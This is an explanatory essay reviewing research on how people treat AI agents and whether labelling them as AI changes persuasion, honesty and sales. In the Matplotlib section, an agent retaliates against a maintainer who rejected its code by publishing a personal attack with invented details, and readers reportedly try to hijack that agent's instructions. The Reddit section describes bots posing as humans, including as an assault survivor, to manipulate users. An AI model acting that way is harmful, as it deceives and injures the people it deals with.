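Nobody was testing self-driving cars around Maryland at the time, so few of these drivers can have learned from experience that such cars give way. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked at recordings from American cities where Waymo has run its driverless cars. When drivers changed lanes in front of a Waymo, they left a median gap of 7.6 metres, compared with 9.6 metres in front of human-driven cars nearby. Drivers cutting in front of a Waymo were also going faster, but the difference in gaps was almost as large when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. But the most extreme cut-ins, at under 5 metres, were less common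 in front of a Waymo (9% against 14%).

These recordings show how people treat a recognisable machine that also drives like one, so the 2-metre difference isn't a label effect. Alhuraish and colleagues think that some drivers may exploit the Waymo's caution, while others may simply have learned that it brakes reliably. Only the first is close to aggression, and we can't tell which it was from the length of a gap. To isolate the label, researchers would have to put Waymo's sensors on cars with human drivers, or hide them on a real Waymo.

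Cyclists don't seem to react much either. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), most said that whether the vehicle had a driver hadn't much affected how they interacted with it, though some had been more cautious.

### Vandalism and the case for labelling cars

Some people have deliberately attacked driverless cars. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown set an empty Waymo on fire. But there was no unmarked Waymo for comparison, and the attackers may have been angry at the company or the technology, or excited by the crowd. We also can't tell from news reports how often such attacks happen per mile driven.

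People feared that labelling self-driving cars would attract abuse before most of these cars existed. TRL describes a 2016 study of public attitudes in which some people imagined taking advantage of automated vehicles or "bullying" them, and a 2014 report that raised concerns about pranksters jumping out in front of them. By contrast, AutoInc.'s *Drivers should know if they are sharing the road* reports that AAA, the American motoring association, wants the public to be able to recognise self-driving vehicles quickly and easily.

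The best argument for labelling automated cars is that it helps other drivers predict what they will do. Jenness and colleagues note early signs that other drivers hit automated cars from behind more often, perhaps because these cars obey the law where people expect a human driver to break it. A driver who knows that the car ahead will stop at a yellow light can leave more room, but the same knowledge would also help a driver who wanted to cut in.

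So far there is only weak evidence that drivers bully cars marked as driverless. Soni and colleagues' small test and the unanalysed overtaking counts point towards pushier driving, but the much larger highway experiment found no clear increase in tailgating or cutting in. I would therefore not leave a car unmarked just to protect it from other drivers. But the highway experiment should be repeated where people meet driverless cars every day, because the argument that drivers will bully these cars depends on drivers having learned that the cars will give way.

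### Rudeness to chatbots and robots

Measured rates of abuse depend on what researchers count and which machine they study. UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019), on gender and digital assistants, cites an estimate by the voice-assistant company Robin Labs that at least 5% of interactions were sexually explicit. Some of those users were probably testing what the assistant would say, so the figure isn't quite a rate of abuse.

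*Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations between people and Cleverbot, an early chatbot. People swore more at Cleverbot and sent it more but shorter messages. But Cleverbot often replied with nonsense, which may have provoked the swearing, and people chatting with friends have relationships to protect. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same irritating partner, tell half of them that it was human and the other half that it was a machine, and compare how often each group insulted it.

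People also obstruct machines that are visibly robots. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić and colleagues (2015) describe children in a Japanese shopping centre who blocked a robot's path and sometimes hit it. The team programmed the robot to move towards adults when it estimated that abuse was likely. This does not show whether the children would have treated a person in the same spot any better.

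Chatbots have responded less consistently. For *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) sent sexual and abusive messages to a range of systems. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, but some experimental chatbots gave replies users could take as flirting, and others were aggressive in return. Current models are very different, so these findings are mainly of historical interest.

### Lying to a machine

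The evidence on dishonesty is better, because experimenters can measure lying without identifying who lied. They ask people to toss a coin in private and pay them for each head they report. In ten tosses, honest people will average five heads. If a group reports an average of 5.5, its members have reported about one in ten of their tails as heads, and if it reports 6.5, they have done so for three in ten.

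Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used reports of this kind in two experiments with 866 people. Participants cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a human. Giving the machine human features made no difference, so the gap doesn't seem to come from a robotic manner.

People reporting to a human were especially reluctant to claim unlikely results, such as nearly all heads. This suggests that they worried about looking like liars, a different motive from not wanting to hurt anyone. In both cases the experimenters paid, so cheating took nothing from the machine. An AI label could therefore increase lying even if everyone knew that a human would bear the cost. In the cooperation and bargaining games, by contrast, people treated a machine better when they knew that someone would collect its earnings.

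In the second experiment, people who were inclined to cheat preferred to report to a machine when they had the choice. A company that lets customers file claims with either a human or an automated system may therefore find more false claims in the automated channel, even if the label makes nobody less honest, because customers inclined to cheat would be more likely to choose it.

In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that consumers were more willing to behave unethically towards an AI than towards a human, and attributed this to people expecting to feel less guilt. This fits with the findings that Americans reported less guilt after exploiting an AI, and that Wang and colleagues' students broke promises to cooperate more often with AI agents than with people.

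These results may not hold for tax returns or insurance claims. Nobody can check a private coin toss, but a tax authority can audit a return, and people may think software is better than a clerk at spotting false figures. If so, the AI label could make some of them more honest. Participants in the coin-toss experiments also had little to lose if someone suspected them of lying.

### Does it carry over to people?

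People who get used to pushing in front of machines might start doing the same to humans. There is weak evidence of this in TRL's junction task. Drivers accepted an average gap of 4.4 seconds when 80% of the traffic was self-driving, compared with 4.6 seconds when 20% was (p = 0.04). But they didn't leave clearly less room in front of self-driving cars than in front of human-driven ones in either kind of traffic. If the difference between the two kinds of traffic is real, human drivers in the mostly automated traffic may have got less room too. However, only 19 of the 108 drivers' crossings in that traffic were in front of a human-driven car, and the effect was barely significant.

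Mutzner and colleagues found no carry-over from their public goods game, but players there hadn't treated the supposed AI badly. To test for carry-over properly, researchers would need to get people to insult or cheat an agent labelled as a machine, then observe how they treat a stranger, ideally some weeks later as well.

### The Matplotlib case

Agents that can publish on the internet can also harm people who reject them. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents work with little supervision. According to Willison (2026), the submission was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile was full of the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the submission.

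Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in any new code. The maintainers had also set this task aside as practice for human newcomers, a purpose it could serve only if one of them did it. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken to make the change. The agent lost its chance because it was an AI, but the refusal was neither rude nor aggressive. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

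The agent then published a roughly 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. It complained that the maintainer had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. According to the opening of Shambaugh's first post, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched for personal information and presented invented details as fact. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition.

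It isn't certain that the agent did this alone. Shambaugh found that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that period. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator also shared the agent's instructions, which called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down or let humans "bully or intimidate" it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI.

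Given those instructions, the agent's hostile answer to a refusal isn't very surprising, and other agents might have politely moved on. The case shows that an agent can retaliate, but not how often agents do. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

A reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog said that others had targeted the agent by filling its pages with text designed to make Anthropic's Claude models stop working and with attempts to hijack its instructions. If that is accurate, they were deliberately obstructing an agent they knew to be a machine, using methods that would not work on a person.

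Knowing that the attacker was an AI helped Shambaugh, who understood that the rant didn't come from an obsessive human who might turn violent. But the label didn't show who was responsible. The operator stayed anonymous and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh has called for rules that would make operators liable and traceable, and would require AI agents to identify themselves.

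## Sales, work and services: field experiments

Far more people meet AI agents as customers, borrowers or job applicants than as software maintainers. Several companies have let researchers run experiments on these encounters, with real loans, debts and jobs at stake. Some experiments varied the AI label on the same agent. Others compared human workers with an AI that everyone was told or could easily hear was an AI, so their results may also reflect other differences between the AI and the workers.

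### Selling loans in 2019

The best-known result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the offer as an attractive loan renewal, which customers accepted or turned down within a minute.

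According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the study's publisher, the bot told some customers at the start of the conversation that it was a bot, told others only later, and never told the rest.

Without a label, the bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%. This is a relative fall, so if 20 in every 100 customers had bought from the unlabelled bot, about 4 would have bought from the labelled one. The label therefore cut the bot's sales from four times those of inexperienced workers to about 0.8 times (4 × 0.203).

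Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and ended calls much sooner. They also rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as the unlabelled one. Luo and colleagues think these perceptions explain the lost sales. That is plausible, but the short calls could instead have caused the low ratings, because someone who cuts a call short hears less of what the bot knows and may then rate it as ignorant. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary customers' beliefs about the bot's competence and see whether sales recover. Immediate hang-ups can't fully explain the drop in sales, because it remained when the team accounted for hang-ups and unanswered calls.

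The published abstract describes customers only as curt, as many people also are with human telemarketers. The Fox School of Business press release *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020) went further, describing the customers as brash and rude.

The loss was smaller when the bot disclosed late that it was an AI, and among customers who had used AI before. Whether customers were worse off for not renewing a loan depends on the loan.

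### Would a bot lose as many sales today?

The 2019 result may not carry over to current voice agents. That bot delivered a structured pitch, and customers had under a minute to judge it, so the label was one of the few clues they had. A longer, freer conversation gives customers more evidence of an agent's ability. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a newer sales agent that still follows a playbook, which its developers derived from recorded calls, but interprets what customers say and generates its replies in real time.

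Customers have also changed since 2019, when it was reasonable to assume that a bot would misunderstand any question outside its script. Even then, people with AI experience reacted less badly, and far more people have that experience now.

But these reasons for doubt don't show that the loss has shrunk. A better agent also sells more when it isn't labelled as an AI, so labelling it can lose more sales. Some customers may now suspect a scam when they hear "AI" on an unexpected call about money. The setting also matters, because customers lose nothing by dismissing a loan offer they didn't ask for.

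### Truck drivers and a bot that says "uh"

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller effect of a label. YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches loads with truck drivers, had a voice chatbot call 11,000 drivers. The chatbot asked each driver about a particular load and whether their truck was empty. A human then called interested drivers back about the price. These drivers make their living from such loads, so they had more reason to listen than someone hearing a sales pitch.

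Xu and colleagues varied both the label and the way the bot talked. In some groups the bot used interjections such as "well" and "super", in others fillers such as "that, uh", and in others both. Four of the six groups form a two-by-two design that crosses the label with the way the bot talked. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the estimates in their online appendix.

| How the bot spoke | Label | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
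|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | No | 85% | 35% |
| Plainly | Yes | 74% | 36% |
| With interjections and fillers | No | 92% | 49% |
| With interjections and fillers | Yes | 87% | 50% |

The label cut responses by 11 percentage points for the plain-speaking bot and by 5.5 points for the human-sounding one. The share of drivers who did not respond rose from 15% to 26% with the plain-speaking bot and from about 8% to 13% with the human-sounding one, an increase of just over 70% in both cases. Drivers were more willing to respond to the human-sounding bot with or without the label, but human-like speech reduced the label's effect only when measured in percentage points, not as a relative increase in non-response.

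UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that a company can be honest about its bot and still perform well if the bot sounds human. This holds in comparison with an unlabelled, plain-speaking bot, since the labelled, human-sounding bot got about as many responses and interested far more drivers. But a company that already has a human-sounding bot would lose responses by labelling it.

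More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the label made no detectable difference to how many drivers showed interest in the load. For the plain-speaking bot, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points less interest to 4 points more, so a large loss is unlikely. Among drivers who responded, those who had heard the label were about 7.5 points more likely to be interested. Perhaps the label mostly drove away people who would have said no anyway. If so, the headline figure of 11% overstates how much the label hurt the company, which needed drivers for its loads rather than conversations. However, interested drivers may not have gone on to book, and the study's figures don't cover what happened after the human dispatcher called back.

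The wording of the label may also have weakened its effect. The bot introduced itself as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics" (in translation), but after the driver replied, it said "I am the dispatcher". A busy driver could easily have missed the first statement or taken the second as a correction. Human-like speech, such as saying "uh", may have worked partly by making the label less believable. The unlabelled bot also called itself the dispatcher, so the labelled bot was compared with a caller that implied it was human, not with one that gave no indication either way.

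Fillers alone raised interest by about 20 points, more than fillers and interjections together (13 points) or interjections alone (10 points), so more human-like speech was not always better. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the calls are older, since the company had already adopted the human-like speech by December 2022. Like the 2019 experiment, this one therefore describes how people reacted to bots from before the current generation.

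### Borrowers who promise a machine to pay

Choi and colleagues studied an online lender in China that used AI callers to phone borrowers after a missed payment. They compared the AI callers with human callers, but did not vary whether borrowers were told that the caller was an AI. Borrowers could easily tell from the AI's synthetic voice that it was not human.

The lender took a random tenth of its larger cases in which a borrower was late for the second time, and split them in half. Humans called one half from the start. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, and then humans took over. By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money from borrowers whom the AI had called. Once humans took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. A year later it was still 0.7 points, about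 1% of what the lender collected from borrowers whom only humans had called.

Call records from the first day give some idea of what went wrong. In the first call each borrower answered, adjusting for the time of day, conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter than those with human callers. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human, and those who did promise the AI were 20 percentage points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human.

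The gap in kept promises is probably real, even though the lender recorded promises differently for the two kinds of caller. The AI recorded only promises to pay the same day, while humans also recorded promises to pay the next day. This should have lowered the share of promises to humans that were kept by the end of the first day, but that share was still higher than the AI's. A research assistant who read a sample of transcripts found that 16 of 100 promises recorded by the AI were not promises. If those borrowers paid as often as people who had promised nothing, correcting the error would shrink the 20-point gap by only two or three points.

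Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, or may find breaking one less unpleasant when no human is there to see it. The first explanation fits the broken agreements among Wang and colleagues' students, and the second the coin-toss experiments. But borrowers who make promises to an AI may differ from those who make them to a human, so this isn't a clean test of how binding the promises felt.

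The AI was also a worse caller for reasons unrelated to borrowers knowing it was a machine. It sorted what borrowers said into seven categories and answered from a script. Humans rang 29% more often and could adapt to what they heard. After the first day, they also called borrowers' parents and colleagues more often, until the lender stopped all such early calls in April 2022. The AI still collected 9 points less in the first four days after that change. Borrowers were hardly more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human, which suggests that an instant dislike of machines was not the main problem.

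The AI's poor calling is a weaker explanation for the lasting damage. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues checked whether other weak starts did lasting damage. Collections also began lower when the first caller was a human who was inexperienced or called at a weekend, but they caught up, usually within days. So something about the AI may have put borrowers off the company. But these human callers still collected far more than the AI did, so a human who collected as little as the AI might have done the same harm.

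*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which AI callers sought overdue payments without revealing that they were AI. They collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when they were correctly instructed to sound positive with people who were slightly late and negative with people who were repeatedly late. With the wrong instructions, the AI callers did worse than humans because they kept following those instructions regardless.

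The two studies used different systems and instructions, and neither varied whether borrowers were told the collector was an AI, so together they don't show that AI collectors succeed until people recognise them. A lender could test this by having the same human-sounding collector tell half of the borrowers that it is an AI.

### Job applicants who chose the machine

The evidence most favourable to disclosed AI comes from job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI, called Anna, said at the start of every call that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision, so the label again did not vary across AI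 interviews.

Applicants assigned to the AI were more likely than those assigned to a human to receive a job offer (9.7% against 8.7%), to start the job (6.6% against 5.6%) and to be there a month later (5.4% against 4.6%). The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do as well as they did or worse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds that the people hired through the AI were no less productive.

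The AI seems to have done well by being thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviewers'. The benefit of this behaviour could easily hide harm from telling applicants that they were talking to an AI. 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. Some of those people would presumably have stayed if it hadn't told them, at least until they worked out what it was. A further 7% of interviews had technical problems, but the AI produced more job offers despite both.

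The recruiters who made the decisions knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those interviews higher scores than the ones they had conducted themselves. Some of the extra offers may therefore reflect how recruiters judge AI interviews rather than how applicants behaved in them. As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, the results also come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

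Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI. The procedure may have pushed them towards it, because the AI phoned people who were slow to answer the invitation, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. But when human recruiters asked people who applied in person, 69% still chose the AI. Even among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% chose it.

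This doesn't have to mean that they liked talking to a machine, since the AI could interview them straight away, while a human had to find a time. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience among the likely reasons, along with a more standardised interview and the impression that an AI is fairer. The last reason has some support. In a survey after the interview, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so these figures are rough.

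Applicants who chose the AI also scored slightly lower on the language test (3.1 against 3.4 out of 6), perhaps because people who are less sure of their English prefer to make mistakes in front of a machine. Customers buying embarrassing products, such as haemorrhoid cream, may also prefer a machine, just as borrowers may find it easier to break a promise that no human heard. If so, telling customers that the agent is an AI would help to sell such products, and a human-sounding bot without that disclosure would lose the advantage. The interview experiment supports this only indirectly, since applicants had other reasons to pick the AI and a human listened to the recording afterwards.

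Other employers have had less success with AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), a company invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. There was no comparison group with a human interviewer, so we can't tell how many applicants were put off by the AI rather than by a long interview.

### When and how to tell people

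Luo and colleagues' results seem to favour late disclosure for the seller, but a late label keeps sales up by leaving customers misinformed while they listen to the pitch. They can still take the label into account if it comes before they decide, but after they have bought, it is too late to inform the purchase.

De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with real chatbots in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*. In one, participants who believed strongly that humans are superior to other species, an attitude the researchers call speciesism, trusted the company less when the bot said it was a bot during the chat, but not when they learned this beforehand. Participants low in speciesism didn't lose trust either way.

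The two results are easier to reconcile given that "before" meant different times in the two studies. In Luo and colleagues' study, customers heard the label in the first seconds of a call they hadn't asked for, when the easiest response was to end the call. In De Cicco and colleagues' study, participants learned about the bot before the interaction began. A company whose customers start the conversation can tell them on the page where they open the chat, which seems to be the moment when disclosure does the least harm. A company that calls people has no such page, but it could send a message first.

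De Cicco and colleagues also found that telling people during the chat that they were talking to a bot lowered their trust in the company, even if they already knew. If that holds outside the experiment, the reminder itself lowers trust, since these people learn nothing new from it. The loss of trust disappeared when the bot had a warm, sociable style, much as human-like speech helped with the truck drivers. These experiments measured trust and the intention to buy, not purchases, so they don't show how many sales a reminder would lose.

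There is less evidence about how to word the disclosure. If customers buy less because they assume a bot is ignorant, having the bot say how good it is might help. Vague advice to treat a labelled bot like a human didn't help in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment. A specific, accurate claim that matters to the customer, such as how often the bot resolves a problem without a callback, might work better.

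Companies can also explain why they are using an AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment to test this. A phone agent built on a large language model books appointments for a technology company, and for some customers it adds a sentence giving a reason for using AI, such as that they can get an earlier appointment. The experiment measures whether the customer books. Both versions of the agent need to say equally clearly that they are AI, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the reason. The registration only describes a plan, so it can't yet show whether giving a reason helps.

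The evidence for offering people a human is stronger. In the interview experiment, the offer did the company little harm. The published totals imply that 9.2% of applicants who had a choice received a job offer, which is between the rates for those assigned to a human and those assigned to the AI, and not clearly different from either. Most people still chose the AI, so the offer didn't overwhelm recruiters with interviews. More people might choose the human where the AI is slower or worse, or where they have more to lose.

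In debt collection, the benefit came from having a human take over rather than from offering a choice. The lender recovered most of the shortfall within days of replacing the AI, but not all of it. When a company asks people to do something unpleasant, it may be better to have a human make the first call and leave the AI to send reminders. Borrowers with good credit scores mostly seemed to need only a reminder. In a separate comparison of small debts, where the AI kept calling indefinitely, its long-run shortfall among these borrowers was about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 overall.

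### The field experiments side by side

In the first four rows, the same bot made calls with and without a label, so the label caused the differences. In the last three rows, people knew or could hear that the agent was an AI.

| Study | Year | Setting | Sample | What varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2019 | Loan sales calls | Over 6,200 customers, all groups | Label before the conversation, or none | Purchases down 79.7% |
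| Luo and colleagues | 2019 | Loan sales calls | Same experiment | Label later, or none | Smaller loss of purchases |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | Calls offering loads to truck drivers, plain-speaking bot | 11,000 drivers, all groups | Label at the start, or none | Responses down 11 points, no clear change in interest |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | Same calls, human-sounding bot | Same experiment | Label at the start, or none | Responses down 5.5 points, no clear change in interest |
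| Choi and colleagues | 2025 | Debt collection calls | Random subset of over 22 million late-payment cases | Recognisable AI or human for the first four days of calls | 12 points less collected by day 5, 0.7 points less after a year |
| Jabarian and Henkel | 2025 | Job interviews | 53,660 applications | Labelled AI or human interviewer | Job offers up from 8.7% to 9.7% |
| Jabarian and Henkel | 2025 | Job interviews | 13,396 applications | Nothing; applicants chose their interviewer | 78% of those who chose picked the AI |

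## Persuasion and emotional support: whether knowing protects people

A customer who hangs up on a labelled sales bot costs the company money but may have avoided a bad loan. The argument that disclosure protects people builds on examples like this. It holds that people who know they are talking to an AI will be more guarded, that being guarded makes them harder to influence, and that being influenced less will spare them harm. Any of these steps could fail. The argument also assumes that people don't already know they are talking to an AI. The receptionists who answered Google's calls in 2018 seemed not to know, but someone who opens a chatbot usually does.

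### A label on a persuasive chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what a label does when a chatbot is trying to change someone's mind. In July 2026 they had 1,500 adults in the UK rate a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a bot that argued for it, and then rate it again. They used 60 policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in earlier research. They instructed the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal.

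One group saw no label. A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The team's planned statistical model estimated the difference at 0.06 points, and an equivalence test rejected differences of 3.7 points or more in either direction.

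The label didn't make people more guarded either. Those shown it rated the chatbot about as warm and about as manipulative as those who weren't, and equivalence tests also supported both results. Of the people shown the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it.

The most likely explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. So a label is close to useless when people already know, but this experiment can't show whether knowing protects them. Testing that would require a comparison group that believes it is dealing with a human.

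### When people believe the other party is human

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, came closer to this. They gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by the language model GPT-4o, in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Only 31% of those told nothing thought that an AI had written the message, so the AI label would have been new information to most people. About nine in ten or more of those who saw a label believed it.

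The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, and a small, non-significant difference compared with the human label. But older people's views moved about 3 points less when they read that the author was an AI rather than a human. The word "expert" may have helped the AI. Written messages also can't respond to doubts as a chatbot can, so this result alone is weak evidence about conversations.

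Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when labelled as written by an AI. But people may call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion. In another experiment in the survey, participants rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

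Two experiments on conspiracy theories did involve conversation, but their results conflict. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other poorly supported belief they held. The researchers introduced it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". People's confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no detectable difference between the two introductions. However, the word "expert" did not clearly signal a human. Only 45% of the people given that introduction wrote comments showing that they took their partner for a person, while 21% suspected an AI.

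Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a more elaborate deception. Their participants all held a negative view of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease, which they debated with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that their partner was an AI, while others thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the partner seem human, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

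Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 points when they thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening to argue with. Participants rated the AI as less neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. This correlation doesn't show that seeming neutral makes a partner more persuasive, because people may also see a partner as neutral after being convinced.

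The true gap may be smaller than 5.9 points. Ballot and colleagues replaced 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that condition. People who see through the deception may be harder to persuade in general, and similarly sceptical people stayed in the AI condition. If the 87 had moved as much as people who knew about the AI, including them would reduce the gap to about 4 points. If they hadn't moved at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

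Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of chatbots. The stronger deception could also explain the difference. Knowing that they're dealing with an AI seems to make people less persuadable only when they would otherwise be fairly sure it was a human, and even then most people who knew weren't immune.

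### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same AI label, but their card added that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The card named the position the bot would argue for, quoted part of the instructions and explained that the bot would use facts and expert opinions. It also warned that the bot had been told not to mention its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as with the label alone.

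This is intent disclosure, and it worked here even though the label had not. People who read the longer card found the conversation more manipulative and argued with it more in their heads, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also stayed in the chat slightly longer than people who saw no label, so early exits don't explain the smaller change. The result is more surprising because everyone in the study knew the chat came from "a campaign promoting this policy". They could have guessed that the bot would take a side, but an explicit statement still made a large difference.

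The table compares the effects on a 100-point scale. The first interval is a conversion of the 90% interval that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about a policy | AI label or no label | 0.1 points more | 2.4 less to 2.5 more |
| Written message about a policy | AI label or no label | 0.1 points more | 1.7 less to 2.0 more |
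| Written message about a policy | AI label or human label | 1.0 points less | 2.9 less to 0.8 more |
| Debate about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | AI label or human label | 5.9 points less | 9.2 less to 2.6 less |
| Chat about a policy | AI label with intent and instructions, or AI label alone | 6.8 points less | 9.3 less to 4.4 less |

The longer card combined several pieces of information, and we can't tell which of them mattered. The warning that the bot would hide its goal may account for much of the effect, since it suggests dishonesty. A campaign that didn't tell its bot to hide anything would have a milder card, which might have less effect. People might also stop noticing such cards after seeing a few dozen. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In real life, some people would close the window as soon as they read that a chatbot wanted to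 change their opinion, just as many customers cut short their calls with a labelled sales bot.

Another experiment supports the idea that guarded people are harder to influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Before the chat, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The strongest warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It made the chat 28% less effective at correcting the misconception (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%), and a milder version made it 23% less effective. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more,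 so they seem to have resisted the chatbot rather than ignored it.

But even with that warning, more than two-thirds of the chatbot's effect remained, and about half remained when people had read a chatbot's instructions. Being on guard makes people harder to persuade, but they can still be persuaded, particularly by a chatbot that can answer every objection with a relevant fact.

### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

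Someone reading an online forum has much less reason to suspect an AI than someone who has opened a chatbot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and checked the comments before posting them.

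The bots wrote 1,783 comments. For some of these, a second AI model first guessed the recipient's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The team measured how often users marked their view as changed, which they did for 18% of the tailored comments, The Decoder reported. iAfrica reported that, in the team's draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that no user of the forum had raised the possibility that an AI wrote them.

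Ordinary forum comments are a loose baseline, since people write them for many reasons besides changing someone's mind. The experiment also had no labelled bots, so it can't show how much a label would have reduced the bots' success.

The forum's moderators were furious when they found out. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the forum banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments. One bot had posed as a sexual assault survivor and another as a Black man, a moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The instructions to the AI also included the false statement that users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

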